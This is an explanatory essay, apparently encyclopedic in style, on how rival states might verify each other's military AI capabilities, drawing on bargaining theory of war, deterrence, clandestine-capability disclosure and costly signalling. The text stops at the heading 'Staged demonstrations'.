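# Mutual Verification of Military AI Capabilities Between Rival States

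## What would a state need to know about a rival's military AI?

Mutual verification of military AI capabilities is a proposed arrangement in which two rival states would each let the other determine how strong its AI-enabled forces are. States have long counted each other's ships, photographed airfields and intercepted radio traffic to help them decide whether to arm, look for allies, negotiate or fight. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that deterrence, assurance and arms control all depend on credible information. AI makes that information harder to get because much of the strength it gives an army consists of files, programs and skills, and much of the rest is in civilian buildings.

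### Where the strength lies

A modern AI model is a large network of connected simple arithmetic units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model responds to any input. RAND, the American policy research organisation, describes the weights as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, even if they did not build it.

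In training, a program feeds the network an enormous number of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning then trains the model for particular work on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A hospital might use X-ray images, while an air force might use radar returns or drone footage. Running the finished model, or inference, means giving it a new input and using the weights, now fixed, to produce an output. A single run takes very little computation compared with training, but a military still needs a great many chips if it wants thousands of copies working at once, or wants each copy to reason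 at length before it answers.

The field calls those chips and the machinery around them compute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names compute as one of three inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the code that turns data into a model), and says that all three depend on skilled people. For military purposes, the scarce data are probably recordings from a country's own sensors and of its enemies' equipment, which no developer can gather from the public internet. An army needs both engineers who can adapt a model and officers who know when to distrust it.

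A military AI model depends on other software to bring it information from sensors and carry its outputs to commanders or weapons. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, describes a military drone as a collection of subsystems, including sensors, navigation, targeting and firing. Each often has its own algorithm, and only some of those algorithms involve AI. The same is true at the scale of a whole force. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is used mostly in the second, to sort incoming information fast enough for a commander to use it. They also report that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government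 for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure progress on the version of this system that includes allies. The Pentagon has not solved the problem of assessing its own system, and a rival would find it harder to do so from outside.

A state would also need to know about its rival's factories. Software that can pilot a drone is of little use to an army without drones, and a plant that makes cars or consumer electronics today may be able to make drones after retooling. This capacity doesn't appear in a count of weapons, but it may decide a long war. Harack and colleagues draw on bargaining theory to distinguish power, such as tanks, from its "roots", such as the coal and steel that go into them. Chips are a root of power in this sense, and they are unusually easy to convert to military use. A steelworks needs time to change its product, whereas a data center that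 serves commercial customers can start on military work as soon as somebody loads a different program.

### Four things to find out

The question of how strong a rival is breaks into four, and evidence that settles one of them may be worthless for another.

The simplest information a state would need is how many chips, drones and factories its rival has, which models it holds, and which units use them. This is the closest to traditional military intelligence, and traditional methods still apply to the physical items.

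A state would need to know how well a rival's military AI works, as well as how much of it the rival has. Ten thousand drones whose software fails to recognise targets in fog are a weaker force than their number suggests. A state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, and Harack and colleagues note that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Proving the lack of an ability is much harder, because the verifier has to rule out everything it has not seen. A successful demonstration therefore sets a minimum for estimates of a rival's strength, but no maximum. A state that wants to look weaker than it is can also sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability.

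How fast a rival's military AI could grow stronger matters because states plan for future wars. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to check a state partly by its "break-out time", roughly the time it would need to build a weapon. An equivalent estimate for AI would have to account for idle factories, but also for changes that need no factory, such as fine-tuning a civilian model for military work, installing it on more machines, or finding a better algorithm. One shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. It also warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. If so, a government may be unable to predict reliably how strong its own AI will be next year.

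Finally, a state would need to know what its rival's AI is for, since a model that schedules hospital supplies can also schedule ammunition. Harack and colleagues leave agreements about intent out of their analysis, arguing that nobody can verify a state of mind, only its observable consequences. Some of those consequences are informative, such as whether engineers have connected a model to a targeting system and whether chips that a government calls civilian are running military programs. Harack suggests that a state could one day give credible evidence about what its chips are running. A rival can hope to learn what an AI system is connected to and what work it does, but it would have to use political judgement to predict what the owner would do with the system in a crisis, as states did with missiles.

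### Capability and compliance

Specialists usually use "verification" to mean something narrower than finding all this out. In United Nations usage, which Mittelsteadt adopts, it means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. This is compliance verification, and it presupposes an agreement. Capability verification means establishing how strong a rival is, whether or not any agreement limits that strength. In both kinds, the prover is the state whose systems are being examined, and the verifier is the state that wants to be convinced. In a mutual arrangement, each state plays both roles. The verifier can also work without the prover's help, through satellites, signals interception and similar monitoring, which arms controllers call national technical means.

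Nearly all the published work on AI verification concerns compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements by controlling hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines limits on research itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data moving in and out of a group of AI chips. It describes AI verification as a young research agenda and links the need for it to future laws and treaties.

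This slant is understandable. Many of the researchers want limits on dangerous AI, so they ask how to police those limits. A treaty also gives them a definite question. If it sets a compute threshold, a quantity of processing above which a violation becomes possible, an engineer can design an instrument to detect when somebody crosses it. The question of how strong a rival is has no such threshold. Intelligence agencies have the most experience with that question, but they seldom publish their methods.

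Some parts of the compliance work carry over better than others. The instruments carry over well, because a method that shows how many chips a building holds, or which program ran on them, yields the same fact whatever the verifier's purpose. The fingerprinting proposal, for example, offers raw evidence of how a state used its compute and leaves others to decide which uses to allow. An analyst could also use that evidence to estimate military strength.

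The usual standard for verifying arms treaties is hard to apply to AI capabilities. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, held that effective verification must catch any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. This standard is forgiving because small violations can go undetected without harm, and the treaty's limit provides a baseline for measuring them. Capability verification has no such baseline, since a training run that stays under an agreed ceiling may produce an excellent model or a poor one, and a state comparing forces needs to know which. Errors in either direction are also harmful, because a state that overestimates its rival may arm against a threat that does not exist.

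States also differ in what they want rivals to believe. A state that is keeping a treaty generally wants its partners to believe it is complying, while one under no treaty may prefer to seem stronger or weaker than it is. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection could expose such a bluff. They add that the governance of military AI has been explored less than that of civilian AI, although military systems are the ones a rival would most want to measure.

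### A silo and a file

Building a missile silo involves excavation, roads and convoys of trucks, all of which a satellite can photograph. Analysts can count the silos, and because a field of them takes years to build, last year's count is a fair guide to this year's.

Photographs cannot always distinguish a banned weapon from a permitted one. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors had to tell the forbidden SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the missiles had different warhead arrangements, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. They stress that any trained expert could check this physical measurement against an objective standard, and they know of no equivalent for AI.

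A weights file, by comparison, is easy to copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which its *Kimi K3* page describes as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly another word for weights). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Copying it takes about two minutes at 100 gigabits per second, or about 21 minutes at a tenth of that speed, and leaves the original unchanged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this with fissile material, whose physical nature restrains anyone who wants more of it, but allows that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. That helps an owner who is watching its own network, but does little for a rival abroad, particularly if the owner is making the copies.

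A military AI model's file looks like any other large file on a disk, and once its owner encrypts it, its contents look like random numbers. Someone who learned the file's size could guess roughly how many weights it holds, but would learn little about what the model can do. Fine-tuning usually changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a version of Kimi K3 adapted to pick out tanks could fill the same 1.56 terabytes as the public one.

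Opening the model's file would not help much either. An expert would find trillions of numbers, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for translating such numbers into concepts people can understand are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. To learn what the model can do, someone has to run it on suitable chips, with inputs that resemble the intended work. A verifier can count missile silos by satellite without the prover's cooperation, but it can get the file only through that cooperation or espionage.

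Military AI includes physical hardware, such as drones and chips, as well as model weights. Satellites can photograph the data centers that house the chips, but they cannot detect what the chips compute.

Even missile silos are no longer covered by a treaty. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces (long-range weapons and the missiles and bombers that deliver them), expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such arms for the first time in decades. Moscow had proposed keeping the main limits in force for a while, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, and Washington answered that it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has less reason to accept limits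 because its arsenal is smaller. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals. American and Russian satellites can still photograph silos, but with no limit to check against, the pictures now show only how strong the other side is.

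## Does hidden strength make war more likely?

Two governments that fight a war and then settle would both have been better off agreeing to the same settlement beforehand, since they would have saved the lives and money lost in the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so. He identified two main obstacles, hidden information about strength or resolve and promises that nobody can enforce, and most later work on the question starts from his answer. Capability verification could reduce the first obstacle but could also make the second worse. Much of the disagreement about whether hidden strength is dangerous comes from this tradeoff.

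### The bargain that war replaces

Fearon assumes that war harms each side and that each has some true probability of winning. He also assumes that leaders do not seek risk, so they value a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Finally, he assumes that the rivals can divide what is in dispute, if necessary by adding payments or concessions on other matters. If these assumptions hold, there is always some division that both sides prefer to war.

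Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. If both know the odds of winning are even, war is worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10). Each prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40, so both would do better than war with any split that gives A between 40 and 60.

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.7, while B believes its own chance is 0.6. A expects 60 from fighting and demands at least that much. B expects 50, so it concedes at most 50, and no bargain is acceptable to both.

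The general condition follows from adding up the two minimum demands. Let *p* be A's estimate of its own chances, *q* B's estimate of its own chances, *V* the value of the prize, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to A and B. A needs at least *pV* − *a*, and B needs at least *qV* − *b*. If these add up to more than *V*, no division can satisfy both, and that happens when

(*p* + *q* − 1) × *V* > *a* + *b*

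If the two states agreed about the odds, *p* and *q* would add up to 1. The left side therefore measures their combined over-optimism, and bargaining fails when this exceeds their combined costs. In the example, the left side is 30 and the costs are 20, so bargaining fails.

Ignorance does no harm in this calculation if it makes both sides pessimistic about winning, because *p* and *q* then add up to less than 1 and the range of bargains widens. Larger losses from fighting also leave more room for error. If each side's losses would be 45, both could be 90 percent sure of victory and a bargain would still exist. Nuclear-armed rivals could therefore misjudge each other's AI quite badly and still be able to settle.

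### Why the rivals do not compare notes

Rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so Fearon concludes that rational leaders can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't. He recognises that leaders also make errors of judgement, but leaves those aside. The remaining question is why the two sides don't share what they know, since doing so would reveal a bargain.

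Rival states don't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to lie. A state that seems stronger gets better terms, so a weak state will claim to be strong, and its rival will discount the claim. In Fearon's model, state B announces what it would fight for before state A decides how much to take. Whatever B would actually fight for, its best announcement is the one that makes A take least, so A learns nothing from it. A strong state may also prefer silence because explaining how it would win gives its rival time to prepare.

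His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about its own recently reformed army. Russia, confident in its strength, refused to make real concessions. Japan was willing to compromise, but it could not have corrected Russia's estimate. Russia would not have believed a simple claim of Japanese strength, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

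States can make their claims more believable by sending signals that a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home. However, the most convincing signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

Even perfect knowledge of strength would leave resolve uncertain. Suppose A and B agree that the odds are even, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would concede 60 in the first case and 80 in the second. If A demands 80 and B's cost is only 10, B fights, and the war is worth 40 to A. Demanding 80 still gets A more on average than demanding 60 whenever A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not. Gartzke (1999) adds in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting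 is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Deterrence and balancing

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening it with consequences. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists what deterrence requires, following the strategist Thomas Schelling. The threat must be clear and credible, it must endanger something the rival values, and the rival must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. Because success depends on what the rival perceives, a force that the rival doesn't know about can't deter it.

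Using the same numbers, suppose that new AI gives B a 0.6 chance of winning, but A does not know this and thinks the chance is 0.4. A calculates that B would concede up to 70, so it demands 70. B would keep only 30 under that demand but expects 50 from war, so it fights. If A had known about the AI, it would have demanded no more than 50, and B would have agreed.

Balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to offset another state's power, needs a different kind of information. Potential allies have to know which state is more dangerous early enough to act. For example, a third state might be willing to help B only if A's chance of winning were above 0.6. If its intelligence agency can say only that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.8, the third state can't tell whether A threatens the region or B is the stronger state. Several such states may each wait for another to be convinced first.

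Timing is harder still, because alliances and shipyards take years to build. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. A government that waited for proof of such a change would begin balancing too late, but acting on rumours might start an arms race against a threat that did not exist.

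### Wars that knowledge does not prevent

Fearon's other obstacle is the commitment problem. A bargain that is better than war for both sides can still fail if one of them would have a reason to break it later, because no world government can hold states to their word. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too.

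One version arises when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.40 if B did. With the prize and costs as before, A needs at least 55 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 50 to leave A alone. Those shares add up to more than the prize, so no division is stable, even though both states know the odds exactly. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars. He thinks a first-strike advantage more likely narrows the range of acceptable bargains and so makes other problems harder to solve.

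A shift in power over time creates the version that matters most for verification. Suppose that the two states divide something worth 1 every year, and that each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, which makes the whole future stream worth 10. War would cost B 1, a tenth of the total. Today A would win with probability *p*₁, and from next year with a higher probability, *p*₂. Fearon shows that B does best to attack now if

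*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b* × (1 − *d*)²

where *d* is the weight on next year, here 0.9, and *b* is B's cost of war. If the odds are even today, B attacks once it expects A's chances to rise above about 0.57. A could offer B everything this year, but one year is only a tenth of the total, and A can't bind itself to go easy on B in all the years after that. B does not need to fear an attack in order to choose war. It is enough that B expects a bad peace.

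Both sides know everything relevant in this example, so capability verification would not prevent the war. It could even cause a war if an inspection showed B that its rival would gain a lead B had not foreseen. Fearon observes that a rising state may do better to limit or give away some sources of its new strength. For AI, that would mean an agreed limit with compliance verification.

### Doubt as a deterrent

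In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) dispute the common view that inspections promote peace. In their model, a big power faces a small one that starts without advanced weapons but can pay to try to develop them. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which always attacks; or an opportunist, which would attack a small power it knew to be unarmed but can be deterred by one it believes to be armed. The model's inspectors are perfectly accurate and cost almost nothing.

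If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is at the mercy of opportunists. In the cases that the economists Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, it therefore always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed. This is called "deterrence by doubt", and Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam Hussein's refusal to dispel suspicions about Iraq's weapons as an example. Because doubt offers some protection, the small power has less reason to buy weapons. When weapons are expensive enough, arming falls so much that even the opportunists are better off not knowing whether it is armed. But doubt also leads some opportunists to attack an armed small power that they would have left alone had they known it was armed.

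This is a serious argument against assuming that more transparency is always safer, but it applies only partly to AI. It depends on weapons being expensive. A country that would otherwise have to build a chip industry might well settle for a bluff, but one that can download a capable model and adapt it cheaply has little reason to bluff. The argument also concerns a strong state and a weak one, rather than two strong rivals.

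A state with several enemies may have another reason to be vague about its strength. Hummel's *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with one neighbour that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would strike pre-emptively if the country seemed to be growing strong. Revealing its strength clearly would provoke one of them, so under some conditions the country does best to stay ambiguous.

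Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, applies deterrence by doubt to present American policy. Chapman, who invests in defence start-ups, argues that China can now match the United States in key areas, so a precise forecast of a war might encourage China to fight. If the range of possible outcomes is wide, an attack may look too risky even when the average outcome is favourable. Fearon's account allows for this, since a greater chance of total defeat can make war less attractive to both sides if they care most about survival. Chapman also worries that start-ups' advertising shows rivals what the United States will be able to do in several years' time, and so lets them attack before the new weapons arrive. This is the preventive war of Fearon's model, except that rivals learn about the weapons from marketing rather than from an inspection.

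### Arming in secret

Fearon's account starts with states that have secrets, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have none and let each choose how much to arm before they bargain. Across a large class of models, they find that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, although this creates a risk of war. On this account, states create uncertainty about their strength on purpose, which would explain why they spend so much on secrecy. It also suggests that states would actively resist better ways of measuring their strength.

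In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a state that could shift the balance of power by arming. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, peace holds because the state knows that arming would provoke an attack, so it doesn't start. If the decision is hidden, the state may be tempted to finish arming before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

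In this illustrative example, the prize is again 100, war costs each side 10, and arming costs 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, and peace on present terms gives it 60. If the rising state arms without being stopped, the declining state's share falls to 30. Each cell lists the declining state's payoff first and the rising state's second.

| | Rising state arms | Rising state does not arm |
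|---|---|---|
| Declining state strikes | 50, 20 | 50, 30 |
| Declining state waits | 30, 60 | 60, 40 |

If the declining state could see its rival arming, it would strike, so the rising state would not arm and both would keep the peace. When it can't see, both states have to be unpredictable. If the declining state always waited, the rising state would arm, and if it always struck, the rising state would not arm and there would be no reason to strike. With these payoffs, the rising state arms a third of the time and the declining state strikes two-thirds of the time, so four times in nine the declining state attacks a rival that has not armed.

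The political scientist William Spaniel, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, says that this leaves out bargaining over the weapons programme itself. The declining state could offer its rival roughly what the rival would gain by arming, removing the reason to arm, even in secret. Such an offer is small enough to be worth making only if arming is expensive. Spaniel thinks inspections help, even though they can't find everything, because they stop a state from using its cheapest and most convenient sites. Debs and Monteiro answer that inspections must also provide information, because a state that doubts it will catch the next attempt in time may still strike. The two positions are compatible, but Spaniel's is more encouraging for AI, because a verifier that could not find every hidden chip might still make a secret programme slow and expensive.

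Debs and Monteiro are more optimistic about transparency than Fearon because they assume that the shift in power is a choice. A government that knows its rival is watching can forgo a secret weapons programme more easily than it can forgo economic growth. Advances in military AI are only partly a government's choice, since much of the technology comes from companies that would be improving their models anyway.

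### A wargame with secret cyberweapons

Uncertainty about an opponent can restrain leaders only if they recognize it. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders overestimate how precise their information is. The results of an experiment with a hidden military advantage are consistent with this argument.

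*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers randomly gave some teams a secret cyberweapon with a high probability of stopping the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. They told other teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had the weapon and was told that the neighbour had one too, while a control group received neither the weapon nor the warning. The briefings described the weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical, hedged language. Teams first faced a seizure of territory, and then an invasion in which the neighbour was considering using nuclear weapons first.

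No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the invasion, 21 percent of the teams with only the cyberweapon used them, as did 11 percent of those with both the weapon and the vulnerability. None of the teams without the weapon did. Use of the cyberweapon rose from 45 percent to 82 percent among teams with no vulnerability, and reached 92 percent among teams with both. A little over 30 percent of the teams without the cyberweapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many teams combined the cyberweapon with plans for air strikes or raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

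Vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among players who had the vulnerability and no cyberweapon, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability restrained their use of nuclear weapons. But some of these teams protected their ability to retaliate by automating the launch decision or handing it to lower-ranking commanders, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

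The result partly supports Fearon's account. Teams with a secret advantage were bolder, as his account of over-optimism predicts. But the vulnerable teams had learned of their neighbour's weapon from their briefing, and that knowledge deterred them without provoking a pre-emptive strike. The evidence is limited because teams had no live opponent, the organisers deliberately made the cyberweapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and the 21 percent probably represents only about half a dozen teams. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still describes the wider debate about when cyber operations destabilise nuclear rivals as full of contradictory assumptions.

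### Would states fight over AI?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the bargaining argument to AI. They point out that AI is hard to count and current methods of assessing it are imprecise, so rivals will probably judge the balance of power differently and could both go to war expecting to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Pruet and colleagues add that a model can often solve a problem when it has a lot of compute for reasoning, even if it fails with a little. A rival that knew exactly which model an army had would still need to know how much compute the army had to run it.

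Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks countries' inability to commit to promises is a bigger danger than hidden strength. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all others. Nothing could hold that country to its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to attack before it developed superintelligence. Delaney expects shared knowledge of AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war overall, but acknowledges that a country might become more alarmed by what it learned.

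Others doubt the premise. One reader who had studied the question told Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, mainly because AI would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces completely. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments dangerously quick to act in a crisis. Lonergan questions whether a state could deter a rival from developing superintelligence, since nobody can define reliable signs that the rival is close. She also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to help nuclear forces stay hidden by making deception easier.

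The security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor, because an army gains little from a model it hasn't learned to use. Another of Delaney's readers expects rivals to see advanced AI mostly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread slowly and out of sight, as those of computers did. In Fearon's terms, a slow change makes preventive war less likely, because the rising state can offset each year's small shift with concessions that year. But if the change is also invisible, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning can diverge for years before a crisis tests them.

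## When do states reveal secret capabilities, and when do they hide them?

A state that fears being underestimated by its rival can show what it has without a treaty or an inspector. Governments do this with parades, missile tests and speeches. They are more reluctant to reveal a weapon that works only as long as the rival doesn't know about it, which is probably true of many military uses of AI.

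### Weapons that exposure can ruin

Some weapons exploit a weakness that the enemy could repair, so they may become worthless once the enemy learns about them, whereas a new tank would still work. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities and explain that a state may lose one by revealing it, but gets no political benefit from it by keeping it hidden.

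A state could compromise by announcing a secret capability without proving it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) doubt that this works, because a government told that its enemy can switch off its missiles will probably suspect a trick.

Green and Long argue that whether a state reveals a secret capability depends largely on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has other ways to do the same job) and the rival's responsiveness (how quickly and cheaply the rival could fix the weakness it exploits). A state is most willing to reveal a capability that it could replace and that its rival would be slow to counter, and most careful to hide a unique capability that the rival could easily defeat.

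According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a secret programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington never hinted at it. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio communications to show that Moscow was lying. Green and Long suggest that it could risk exposing this capability because the United States had other ways of listening, and because changing Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive and unwelcome to a powerful bureaucracy.

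Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which Long summarised in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 podcast from International Security. In the 1960s the US Navy could track these submarines well. Officials kept this secret because tracking gave them a warning of major war that they could hardly get any other way, and because they thought the Soviets could easily respond. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviets built missiles with much longer ranges and moved their submarines closer to home, where other forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its advantage. By the 1980s it was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods, and admirals discussed the subject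 openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The Walker leak is the most informative part of this case because Washington didn't choose it, and the Soviets reacted much as American officials had feared. The evidence that openness worked in the 1980s is weaker. Long judges it fairly effective, but Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* describes a large naval build-up and aggressive exercises near the Soviet Union in the same decade, so it is hard to tell how much the disclosures added.

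David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to the article in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), which also includes Green and Long's response. The reply focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. Diffusion is a different danger from countermeasures, because a rival that cannot defend itself against a weapon may still be able to build one. It also complicates the test of uniqueness, since a state with several ways to do a job may still not want its enemies to learn one of them. This is a serious objection for AI, because developers can learn where to spend their effort from a demonstration that something is possible.

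### In peacetime or in a crisis

Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds for years. In a war, states use what they have. In a crisis, a state might reveal a weapon and make its rival back down, but the rival could then fix the weakness and return two years later. Disclosure is worth losing the weapon's advantage only if the state can make its political gain permanent, for example by settling a border.

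In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more favourable to disclosure in a crisis. Using a formal model of a confrontation between an aggressor and a defender, they found three situations in which revealing a secret weapon is rational. A much stronger state can reveal one instead of moving forces, provided its rival notices and understands. A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can do so to make that rival reconsider. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can do so to restore its reputation.

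The two accounts are less opposed than they look, because a government that expects war next week may gladly accept a two-year delay. But the CSIS report illustrates its model largely with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it shows what would be rational under its assumptions and gives little evidence of what governments do. In the third situation, a burst of displays may be a sign of weakness, if Jensen and colleagues are right to expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States because the Russian army did poorly in Ukraine.

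### Showing the effect and hiding the method

In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) notes that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing the technical details. The United States did roughly this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Green and Long report that it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

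Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, gives a longer account. It relies on public and declassified documents, and Mahnken does not vouch for their accuracy. The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence, and American planners hoped that new bombers would make it spend more. After the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, Soviet spending on air defence grew by 8 percent a year. Washington could also estimate how slowly Moscow would adapt, partly because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, was spying for the CIA. Judging Green and Long's second variable therefore requires good intelligence about the rival, which a state may not have.

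Domestic politics, as well as strategy, influenced when the United States revealed its stealth technology. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced the existence of the technology in August 1980, during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. A rival that treats every disclosure as a strategic message will sometimes misread one made for domestic political reasons.

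Mahnken proposes five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how fast the rival could respond, how much effort a response would take, and how soon the revealing state could take its next step. The last criterion favours disclosure more for AI than it did for bombers, because a developer that replaces its models every few months loses less when a rival learns about the current one.

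Secrecy can make a weapon more expensive and less useful. It added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price of the B-2 stealth bomber. In the 1860s the French army kept the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun, so secret that its soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war of 1870. An army that hides an AI system from its own officers likewise risks going to war before they know how to use it.

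### Why talk is cheap

A statement is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is more convincing, but only if it costs a bluffer more than an honest state. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a state, flying a real drone swarm in public costs 2, and staging a convincing fake costs 15. Only a state with a real swarm would gain from a display, so its rival can believe what it sees. If a fake cost 5, bluffers would gain too, and the rival could not tell from a display whether the swarm was real.

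A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. They differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building large test facilities |
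| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | Now | It can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Bomb shelters are a simpler example of a reducible cost. A government pays for them upfront, but if it goes to war, the lives they save offset part of that expense. Building them therefore suggests it is willing to fight.

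A rival can learn about a state's intentions from most of CSET's examples, but it can learn little about the state's strength, because a country with mediocre models can also build an excellent test facility. To show strength, a state usually has to demonstrate the capability itself.

### Staged demonstrations

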